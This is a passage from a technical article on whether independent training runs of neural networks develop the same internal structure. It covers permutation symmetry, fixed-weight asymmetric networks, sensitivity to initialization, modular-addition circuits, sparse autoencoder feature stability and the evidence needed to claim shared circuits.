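Networks with fixed weights merged better without alignment than standard networks merged after alignment, perhaps because the alignment algorithm does not find the best permutation. But their trained weights were often about as far apart as those of standard networks, so the intervention did not make training produce the same weights each time.

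In the proof, fixed weights of zero are enough to remove the symmetry, but Lim and colleagues found in their experiments that the fixed weights had to be much larger than ordinary starting weights, for example with a standard deviation of 1 instead of about 0.03. Giving each unit a different fixed bias also removes the symmetry in theory, but it had little effect in practice.

### The cost of moving a feature

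Bürgin and colleagues explain this gap between proof and practice. They study layers with the weights

W_eff = F + D ⊙ W,

where F and D are fixed parts of the design and W is trainable. An ordinary layer has F = 0 and every entry of D equal to 1. The masked layers of Lim and colleagues have zeros in D wherever a weight is fixed. Another design of this form, called syre, adds a fixed random number to every weight and slightly rescales the trainable part.

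Even when every unit in such a layer can compute every feature, some features need larger trainable weights in one unit than in another. The realization cost of a feature in unit i is the length of the shortest trainable weight vector w_i that makes the unit compute that feature on the inputs the layer receives. Weight decay penalises large weights, and gradient descent often favors small ones even without it. We can therefore expect features to end up in units where their realization cost is low.

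Suppose two units have fixed weights (3, 0) and (0, 3), all entries of D are 1, and the task needs features with the weights (4, 1) and (1, 3). The trainable weights have to make up the difference:

| Placement | Trainable weights of unit 1 | Trainable weights of unit 2 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) in unit 1, (1, 3) in unit 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| (1, 3) in unit 1, (4, 1) in unit 2 | (−2, 3) | (4, −2) | 33 |

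Without the fixed weights, both placements would cost 27, and the random start would decide between them. With them, the swap costs an extra 30. When D contains only ones, this extra cost is

2‖f₂ − f₁‖² + 2(f₂ − f₁)·(w₂ − w₁),

where f₁ and f₂ are the fixed weights and w₁ and w₂ the trainable weights before the swap. In the example, the two terms are 36 and −6. The first term grows with the square of the fixed weights' size, while the second grows only in proportion to it. Large fixed weights therefore make every swap expensive, whatever the trainable weights are, which explains why their size mattered so much.

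### When the data hide the difference between units

The cost depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If x₁ = x₂ for every input in the example, a unit's output depends only on the sum of its two weights. The two features then have sums of 5 and 4, and both units start from a fixed sum of 3. Either placement needs trainable sums of 2 and 1, at a cost of 2.5. The fixed weights still differ, but the difference doesn't affect the output for any of these inputs, so the units are interchangeable again.

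Real data rarely lie exactly on a line, but they often vary mainly in far fewer directions than there are input coordinates. If they vary in k directions, only the part of each unit's fixed weights in those directions helps separate the units. As the number of units grows, the most similar pair gets closer. Bürgin and colleagues prove that the smallest gap among m units with random fixed weights is at least of order √k · m^(−2/k), and their measurements follow this rate. For 64 units, the factor m^(−2/k) is 1/64 for k = 2, 0.35 for k = 8 and 0.77 for k = 32. Some pairs therefore nearly coincide in two dimensions, while many dimensions leave room to keep the units apart. Fixed biases probably fail for the same reason, since each unit's bias is a single number and the units crowd together on a line.

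Masks that fix some weights at zero fail for a related reason. A unit that gets no input from one pixel of an image can usually recover its brightness easily from the neighboring pixels. Bürgin and colleagues tested this with two random numbers, each copied into between one and ten of 20 input positions. Each unit had a 15% chance of receiving input from any given position. When each number appeared in only one position, most units didn't receive it, and independently trained networks merged well. With ten copies of each, about two thirds of the units received both numbers, and the midpoint barrier was high.

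### Tests on images and synthetic data

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with some weights fixed at zero had barriers about as high as those of standard networks, and aligning the units lowered the barriers about as well in both. These networks had no exact permutation symmetry, but their features evidently still changed places between runs. When the fixed weights were large instead, fully connected networks merged well on MNIST without alignment, but ResNets on CIFAR-10 did so only to some degree.

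Bürgin and colleagues also used activation matching to compare the units directly. They computed the total correlation between paired units under the best permutation, under a random permutation, and with every unit left in place. With large enough fixed weights, leaving the units in place gave nearly as high a correlation as the best permutation, and random permutations gave a far lower one. In networks with the fixed mixture in the activation function, leaving the units in place gave no higher a correlation than a random permutation, which agrees with the higher barriers that Lim and colleagues found for that design.

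The effect of dimension also appeared in training. Bürgin and colleagues generated points from five classes that varied in 2, 8 or 32 directions of a 128-dimensional space, and trained networks with 64 units per hidden layer and large fixed weights. Training accuracy at the midpoint between two trained networks was lower than at the networks themselves, on average by 46.4 percentage points for two dimensions, 15.7 for eight and 6.1 for 32. Each average comes from only two pairs of networks, but the differences are large and have the predicted order.

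Transformers were harder to fix. In a small image transformer, setting the fixed weights to zero made almost no difference. Larger fixed weights made the merged network clearly more accurate, but still much less accurate than the originals. The masks apply to individual weights without regard to attention heads, so some of the symmetries described earlier may survive. Barriers can also have causes other than permutations. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) derives cases in which linear mode connectivity fails even in theory, and relates mode connectivity to continuous symmetries such as rescaling.

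Large fixed weights could also make units match across runs without bringing *learned* features back to the same units. In a layer with 512 inputs, Bürgin and colleagues fixed 64 of each unit's incoming weights, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the other 448 start with a standard deviation of 1/√512. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the fixed weights then contribute 64 to the variance of the unit's sum and the trainable ones only about 0.9. Units with the same index in two runs would have a correlation of about 0.99 before any training. Part of the match after training could therefore come from the fixed weights rather than from learning. Comparing it with the match between two untrained networks with the same F would show how much training adds.

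### A stable assignment limits what the network can learn

The same fixed weights that hold features in place also restrict which features a network can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove this for networks in which the fixed weights dominate. They consider y = αᵀReLU((F + W)x), where the inputs are standard Gaussian and each row of F is a random direction of length 1. The proof has three steps:

1. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. Removing W therefore changes the output by at most ‖α‖‖W‖ in root-mean-square terms.
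2. Without W, the network can only combine random features that never change. An earlier theorem shows that there are single ReLU units which such a combination can't approximate to within an error of about 0.14, unless the number of units times the largest output weight grows exponentially with the number of inputs.
3. If ‖α‖‖W‖ is at most about 0.07, adding W back can't close the gap, so an error of more than 0.07 remains.

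An ordinary network could represent the same target exactly with one trainable unit.

The theorem applies only while the trainable weights stay small. It doesn't show that every network with a stable assignment learns poorly, and Lim and colleagues prove that their masked networks can approximate any target if each unit has few enough fixed weights. In experiments, however, they found that asymmetric networks can take longer to train, especially the ones least like standard networks. Bürgin and colleagues also had trouble training their transformer when they doubled the size of the fixed weights.

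### Two runs from the same starting weights

The shared matrix F acts like a part of the starting weights that all runs share and that training can't erase. The symmetry argument assumes random starting weights, so it doesn't show whether sharing all the starting weights, and letting training change them, is enough to fix the assignment.

Deep networks are much more sensitive to small disturbances than the model of Ren and colleagues. In that model, the unit with the best starting overlap learns the feature, and a small disturbance changes which unit learns it only when two units are almost tied. If the same were true of larger networks, a shared start would usually fix the assignment.

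*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) builds on experiments in which researchers copied a network and trained the two copies on different data orders. Copies made near the start of training ended up with a barrier between them, but those made after the first few passes through the data stayed linearly connected.

Different data orders push the copies apart at every step. To isolate the effect of a single change, Kwok and colleagues altered one copy of a ResNet-20 once, then trained both copies on CIFAR-10 with the same batches and image augmentations. At the start of training, a change of 0.01% of the size of the starting weights reliably produced a large barrier, and so did changing a single weight. The same changes had a much smaller effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, a change had to be about 10% of the size of the starting weights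 to produce a barrier.

Making the network wider and shallower made it more stable, and so did raising the learning rate more slowly at the beginning. Combining the two helped further, but changes made at the start of training still led to a barrier. Adam and weight decay made training less stable. Fine-tuned networks were generally far more stable than randomly initialized ones, although longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

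Permutations don't seem to explain why the copies separate. Aligning the units by weight matching did not lower the barrier. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may have missed a good permutation, but they consider this unlikely because weight matching does lower barriers between networks with independent starts. The copies with larger barriers also had less similar hidden activations according to a version of CKA. Since this measure ignores the order of the units, the copies had apparently learned somewhat different functions rather than the same function with its units reordered.

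In independent runs, part of the barrier comes from the order of the units, and alignment removes that part. Runs with a shared start can have a barrier with a different cause, so a barrier between two networks does not by itself show that their features have changed places.

If changing one weight can separate two copies of a ResNet, rounding differences may also be enough to separate the twin runs described earlier.

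### When the last bit decides which units survive

Ly and Gong (2025) found in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* that even the smallest possible change to the start can alter the assignment. They trained about 500,000 networks in many configurations. Their main example is a VGG-12 with tanh units, trained on MNIST with half the training labels corrupted.

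In this network, several units in the last hidden layer vanish during training, meaning all their incoming and outgoing weights go to zero. A vanished unit can't come back. Its outgoing weights get no gradient because its output is zero, and its incoming weights get none because its outgoing weights are zero. Which units vanish is a matter of placement and is easy to record. Ly and Gong found 1,772 different sets of vanished units across a 255 × 255 grid of starting points in one plane of weight space.

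Ly and Gong then took pairs of starting points at most ε apart and measured the fraction f(ε) that ended with different sets of vanished units. This fraction usually follows a power law, f(ε) ∝ ε^φ. With φ = 1, making the difference ten times smaller would make disagreement ten times rarer. They measured φ = 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude. Flipping the last bit of a stored weight, the smallest change a computer can represent, gave a different set about 48% of the time. Training on a CPU, where the calculation is exactly repeatable, gave the same exponent, so random hardware errors were not the cause.

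Running the same seed twice therefore guarantees the same assignment only if the hardware reproduces every bit. Graphics processors often don't.

The predictions changed much less. Two networks from nearly identical starts disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs on average, and this share also stopped falling as the starts moved closer together (φ = 0.00 ± 0.01). The 48% and the 2.9% are not directly comparable, because two sets count as different if they differ by even one unit. Still, two runs can use different units and give mostly the same answers, even when their starts differ only in the last bit.

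Ly and Gong suggest that the networks have riddled basins. A basin is the set of starting points that lead to one outcome. In a riddled basin, every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere, so measuring the start more precisely barely improves the prediction. They show how this can arise in a network with two tanh units. Identical units stay identical during training, so symmetry creates regions of weight space that training can't leave. If training is attracted to such a region overall but repelled from it at certain points, starts that lead into the region are finely mixed with starts that lead away from it. Ly and Gong check the known conditions for riddling numerically in the small network. They report matching signs in deep networks and call riddling a candidate explanation there.

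At lower learning rates, the predictions and the set of units that vanished also became reproducible, but training performance got worse in most configurations. The units are equally interchangeable at every learning rate, so symmetry alone can't explain the variation between runs, which also requires steps large enough to destabilise training.

The results on sensitivity are consistent if we distinguish between the measures used. Kwok and colleagues found that copies soon become stable in the sense that no barrier forms between them. But these copies still had slightly different hidden activations, so they could also answer some questions differently.

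### How far symmetry explains the placement

The experiments with fixed weights support the symmetry explanation but refine it. Removing the exact symmetry had little effect when units could still take over each other's features without much harm to performance. Units with the same index matched only when swapping them noticeably worsened performance on the actual inputs.

One control would be to draw a new F for every run. Each unit would still have a permanent identity, but no index would be more likely than another to get a particular identity. The symmetry argument would then apply to F and W together, so features should land at random indices again. If they did, it would show that large fixed weights are not enough to make features land at the same indices in every run, and that the runs must also share the identities of their units.

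Fixed weights within a layer also don't explain why the heads for one task formed in different layers in Xu's runs, since there was no symmetry between those layers to break.

These experiments also do not test whether the intervention changes the learning order. They measured barriers, activations and predictions, mostly at the end of training. Large fixed weights make some features easier to learn than others, so they could change the order as well as the placement. If the order stayed the same while the assignment became fixed, that would be direct evidence that order and assignment can vary independently in deep networks, as they do in the solvable model.

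## What it takes to say that two runs developed the same structure

To conclude that two runs developed the same internal structure because they learned the same abilities in the same order, we also have to assume that every network the training procedure can produce that learns these abilities in this order has the same structure. People rarely state this assumption, and comparing outputs can't establish it.

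Whether two runs developed the same structure depends on what "structure" means. The twin run learns everything at the same moment but with its units in other places, so unit indices do not match. Hidden activations need not match either, since Braun and colleagues found networks with equal outputs but very different similarity matrices. The layer a feature sits in, or the method a network uses, may match on some tasks and differ on others.

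Learning in the same order could still be evidence that two runs developed the same structure. The strength of that evidence depends on how often runs with different structures also learn in the same order. Suppose half of all pairs of runs share a structure. If those pairs learn in the same order 95% of the time, and the other pairs do so 80% of the time, then observing the same order raises the probability of a shared structure from 50% to only 54%. When the data largely determine the order, as in the solvable linear model, the two rates will be close and a shared order will be weak evidence.

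### Five kinds of correspondence

Neurophysiologists have a similar problem. Nervous systems that work alike can differ in detail, so researchers compare cells by their genes, function, timing and connections. Trott takes this as a model and proposes five ways in which parts of two networks can correspond:

| Correspondence | What matches | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Both runs have heads that copy names |
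| Developmental | When it forms | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Its layer, or its relative depth | The heads sit halfway through the network |
| Relational | The components it works with | The heads read from previous-token heads |
| Configurational | A region or shape in weight or activation space | The heads' weights lie in the same region |

According to Trott, induction heads meet four of these standards: they do the same thing in models of various sizes, form at similar times, tend to sit at similar relative depths and work with previous-token heads. The last is partly true by definition, because an induction circuit includes both kinds of head. To establish it empirically, a researcher would have to identify the heads by some other test and then show that one kind depends on the other.

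Configurational correspondence also needs care, because a claim about a "region" of weight space makes sense only after the runs are aligned, or if the region's definition doesn't depend on how the neurons are labeled.

### Is function enough?

One could object that only function matters, so if a component in one run does the same job as a component in the other, the two count as the same regardless of when or where each one formed.

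Trott accepts that function is the minimal standard, and probably the only strictly necessary one, for saying that two circuits do the same thing, but finds other kinds of correspondence informative too. If two circuits with the same function form at different times, that is useful to know, especially if some other difference between the models explains the delay. Agreement on several kinds of correspondence can also make us more confident that the circuits are alike. Trott draws a comparison with evolution, where different organisms often achieve the same function in different ways.

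The objection is right for some purposes. Someone who only wants to know whether both networks can copy a name doesn't need to know how they do it. But the objection is much weaker if "function" means the whole network's outputs rather than the contribution of one component. If two programs sort every list correctly but use different methods, deleting the same step from both isn't a well-defined experiment. Anyone who wants to use what they learned from one network to edit another needs to know more than the second network's outputs.

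Trott's reply seems to give too little weight to connections and too much to timing. A circuit consists of components and the connections between them, so claiming that two runs have the same circuit requires showing that their components are connected in corresponding ways. Similar timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because many specialised circuits begin to form between about 2 and 10 billion tokens into training. Two quite different mechanisms could easily appear in that period.

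### The same sums with different frequencies

Modular addition is a good test because researchers can work out nearly everything a small network does. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number p, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 gives 1.

Trained networks typically place the numbers on circles. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p. In an idealised network with one frequency, the score for each possible answer c is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is the correct answer. For p = 7, here are the scores of two such networks, one with frequency 1 and the other with frequency 2:

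| Distance of c from the correct answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 either way | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| 2 either way | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 3 either way | −0.90 | 0.62 |

The two runs learned different features, although both networks get every sum right and have the same loss. The losses match because each network has the same seven scores in a different order. The coordinates of the numbers on the first circle have zero correlation with those on the second. No linear map can predict one set of coordinates from the other, so reordering or rotating the units can't make them match.

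Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied this kind of variation in networks that combine two elements of a group, such as rotations or reorderings of objects. Modular addition is one case of this task. Each group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, which are basic ways to write its elements as matrices. For modular addition, these correspond to the frequencies. The networks turned both inputs into matrices, multiplied them and compared the product with each possible answer.

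Chughtai and colleagues found that every network they examined, across seven groups, two architectures and four seeds each, used this method. But the networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. The researchers call this evidence for weak universality (the same principles in every network) and against strong universality (the same features and circuits).

They also checked by ablation that the features mattered. One network had learned to combine reorderings of five objects using two representations. Removing the product in one representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing, while removing it in the other raised the loss only to 0.0009. Two networks can therefore share a method and still respond differently to the same intervention.

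Here, a symmetry of the task explains part of the variation. If p is prime and the training data contain every pair, multiplying all the numbers by 2 leaves the task unchanged. All frequencies are therefore equally likely when the starting weights favor no number. With p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, so two runs that each learn five would share about 0.45 frequencies on average. The representations for reorderings of five objects are not interchangeable in this way. Across 50 seeds, the networks most often learned the two called "sign" and "standard", usually sign first, and never learned the six-dimensional one.

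However, the features don't always differ between runs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on sums modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. The frequencies compete within each neuron, and which one comes to dominate depends on their strengths and phases in the starting weights. Two runs of such a wide network have the same set of frequencies and differ mainly in which neuron carries which frequency. Reordering the neurons can remove much of that difference.

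McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks with one hidden layer and separate inputs for each number learn all the frequencies. Networks with an added layer or a trainable embedding of the numbers learn far fewer.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks may also differ in the method they use. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to add numbers on a circle. The Clock method adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. The Pizza method averages the two points and works out the answer from the direction of the midpoint.

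The Pizza method can't distinguish between sums when the two numbers being added lie opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a twelve-hour dial, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. In general, the Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which is zero for opposite points. Networks compensate by using several frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

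Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the methods apart. Their "distance irrelevance" ranges from 0 to 1 and is low when the correct answer's score depends on a − b. It was 0.17 for a transformer with constant attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. A second test measures whether small changes to the two inputs affect the output in the same way, as they should under the Pizza method. The similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention. These two networks differ in design as well as seed, but Zhong and colleagues report that small changes to the initialization can also change which method a network learns.

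Two later papers dispute that the methods are fundamentally different. McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza networks are two versions of one algorithm. Their explanation starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, a neuron with a given frequency responds to a limited set of possible answers, and neurons with other frequencies narrow the choice further. The sets are only approximate, so the frequencies don't have to divide p.

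McCracken and colleagues also relabel the *numbers* so that they can compare neurons with different frequencies. In the example with p = 7, giving each number x the new label 2x (mod 7) turns the second circle into the first.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then compared whole groups of neurons that share a frequency. In the first layer of both transformers, these groups trace out the same flat disc, and two dimensions capture more than 99% of the variation. This was also true of the trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. The Pizza method predicts this disc, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit doesn't arise naturally in practice. A network that receives the two numbers side by side forms a doughnut-shaped surface instead, but the disc is a linear projection of that surface.

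This is strong evidence that the first layers are alike, but the outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues found that one network's outputs depend on a − b much more than the other's. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how abstract a description of "the algorithm" can be. The networks do the same thing if they are described only as narrowing down candidates. But two runs with different frequencies still have different features, so someone who removes frequency 17 from one of them can't expect the same operation to affect the other.

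### When the measuring tool has its own seed

For larger networks, nobody can list the features in advance. Many researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They treat each direction as a feature, but the autoencoder also starts from random weights.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of the same Pythia-160M model, using the same text in the same order. They matched the features one-to-one and counted a pair as shared if the two features' input weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their output weights did too. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

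Each comparison used only one language model, so the mismatch came entirely from the autoencoders. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so they were not all noise. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

The size of the mismatch depends heavily on the settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied how many features could be active at once in autoencoders for Pythia-70M. With 64 active features, 64% of the dictionary recurred in all three seeds. With 256, only 3% recurred, partly because most features had stopped responding. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to measure consistency routinely, reports an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features with suitable design choices. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in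 *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, also obtained more stable dictionaries with small changes to the architecture and training.

A mismatch can also mean that two autoencoders describe the same activations along different axes. For example, the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3 span the same three-dimensional space as the coordinate axes, but none of them has a cosine above 0.67 with any coordinate axis, so none would count as shared.

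*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features pointed in different directions each time, but together they occupied a similar subspace. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did less damage to the model's predictions.

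Two features with matching directions don't necessarily do the same thing. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature found by one autoencoder from an image network, separately removed the matching feature found by another autoencoder, and compared the effects on the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the effects was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the second autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

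A formula for the same error at the edited layer shows why direction isn't enough:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the features' activations across the inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.90 and r = 1, the error is 0.29, which exceeds the limit of 0.25 even though both cosines look high. The formula disagreed with the full test on at most 1.3% of pairs in each setting on the first set of test images.

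To compare two training runs of a language model, a researcher should train at least two autoencoders on each. If autoencoders trained on the same model share 42% of their features, and autoencoders trained on different models share 38% by the same measure, most of the mismatch would have appeared even if the models were identical. The measure should compare the features' activations on the same text, because a direction in one model's activation space has no fixed meaning in the other's.

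### Different indices, same mechanism

The opposite error is to compare two lists of heads, find no overlap and conclude that the networks work differently. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*. They asked language models questions such as whether 1923 is greater than 1987, and used activation patching to look for the heads responsible. Activation patching means running the model on one question while replacing a component's activations with those from another question, and measuring how much the answer changes.

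| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that produce the "greater than" signal | 24:5 and 24:7 | 17:1 and 17:11 |
| Head that feeds both | 20:12 | 15:9 |
| Effect of patching each connection | 0.14 and 0.10 | 0.25 and 0.15 |

The lists have nothing in common, but the arrangement is the same. One head feeds two later heads, which influence neurons that promote "Yes" or "No". Adding or subtracting the main direction in the later heads' outputs shifted the answers in both models. Qwen3-4B has only one head in the later role, so even a different number of heads doesn't show that the mechanism is different.

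Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B also answered at least 98% of the questions correctly, but the relevant information appeared earlier and was spread over more components. The study shows that equally accurate models can use similar or different mechanisms, but it isn't direct evidence about the effect of seeds, because these models differ in training data and size.

To show that two runs use different mechanisms, we need a difference that relabelling can't explain. For example, cutting all connections from previous-token heads might stop one network from copying and leave the other unaffected. We should also compare the networks at the same stage of training, because heads can swap roles during a run.

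### Matching the evidence to the claim

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Same order | Tests of each ability with fixed pass marks, at closely spaced checkpoints | Similar loss curves |
| Same predictions | Agreement on individual questions at each stage, compared with chance | Equal accuracy |
| Same features | Alignment tested on new inputs, with rotated and untrained baselines, plus several seeds of any tool that has its own | A high best-match score |
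| Same circuit | Matching components, ablation of each in both runs, and tests of the connections between them | Similar attention patterns |
| Same units | The same indices in more runs than chance predicts | One repeated index |

Curves of invariant statistics, such as the highest induction score in a layer, are evidence about timing but not about connections or indices.

The choice of baseline can change a conclusion about whether features agree. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports an average agreement of 0.196 for the dimensions of trained models, which seems low on its own but is about six times the 0.031 for dimensions computed directly from pixels. Untrained networks shared some structure with one another, but it was very different from what trained networks had learned.

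Two runs are enough for a claim about those two runs, but a claim about the training procedure needs more seeds than people usually train. If a structure is missing from a quarter of all runs, there is still about a 6% chance that ten runs will all have it.

### A claim about induction heads

Suppose someone trains a transformer with two layers of eight heads from two seeds, A and B, and claims that both developed the same induction circuit. The measurements, invented for this example, are:

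| Measurement | Seed A | Seed B |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint that passes the copying test | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Highest-scoring previous-token head | 0:4 | 0:2 |
| Highest-scoring induction head | 1:6 | 1:3 |
| Copying accuracy | 92% | 91% |
| Accuracy without the induction head | 20% | 24% |
| Accuracy without a random head from the same layer | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy after cutting the connection between the two heads | 25% | 78% |

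The first row shows that copying appeared at the same checkpoint in both runs. One ability isn't enough to establish a common order. We would expect the indices to differ because of symmetry, so the difference isn't evidence for or against the claim.

The ablations show that each network relies on its induction head far more than on a random head in the same layer. If the two heads' attention patterns on new text are also clearly more similar than the best match between untrained networks, we can say that both runs have an induction head and use it to copy.

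The last row is a problem for the stronger claim. To cut the connection, the researcher replaces the previous-token head's contribution to the induction head's input with its average and leaves the rest of the network alone. This almost stops copying in seed A but does little in seed B. Perhaps B has a second previous-token head, 0:5, that supplies the same information. Cutting both connections in B together would test this. If accuracy falls to 27%, both networks use the same kind of circuit, with one head supplying the information in A and two in B. If it stays near 78%, B's induction head must get most of its information another way, and the two runs did not develop the same circuit, even though they learned to copy at the same checkpoint with heads that look alike.
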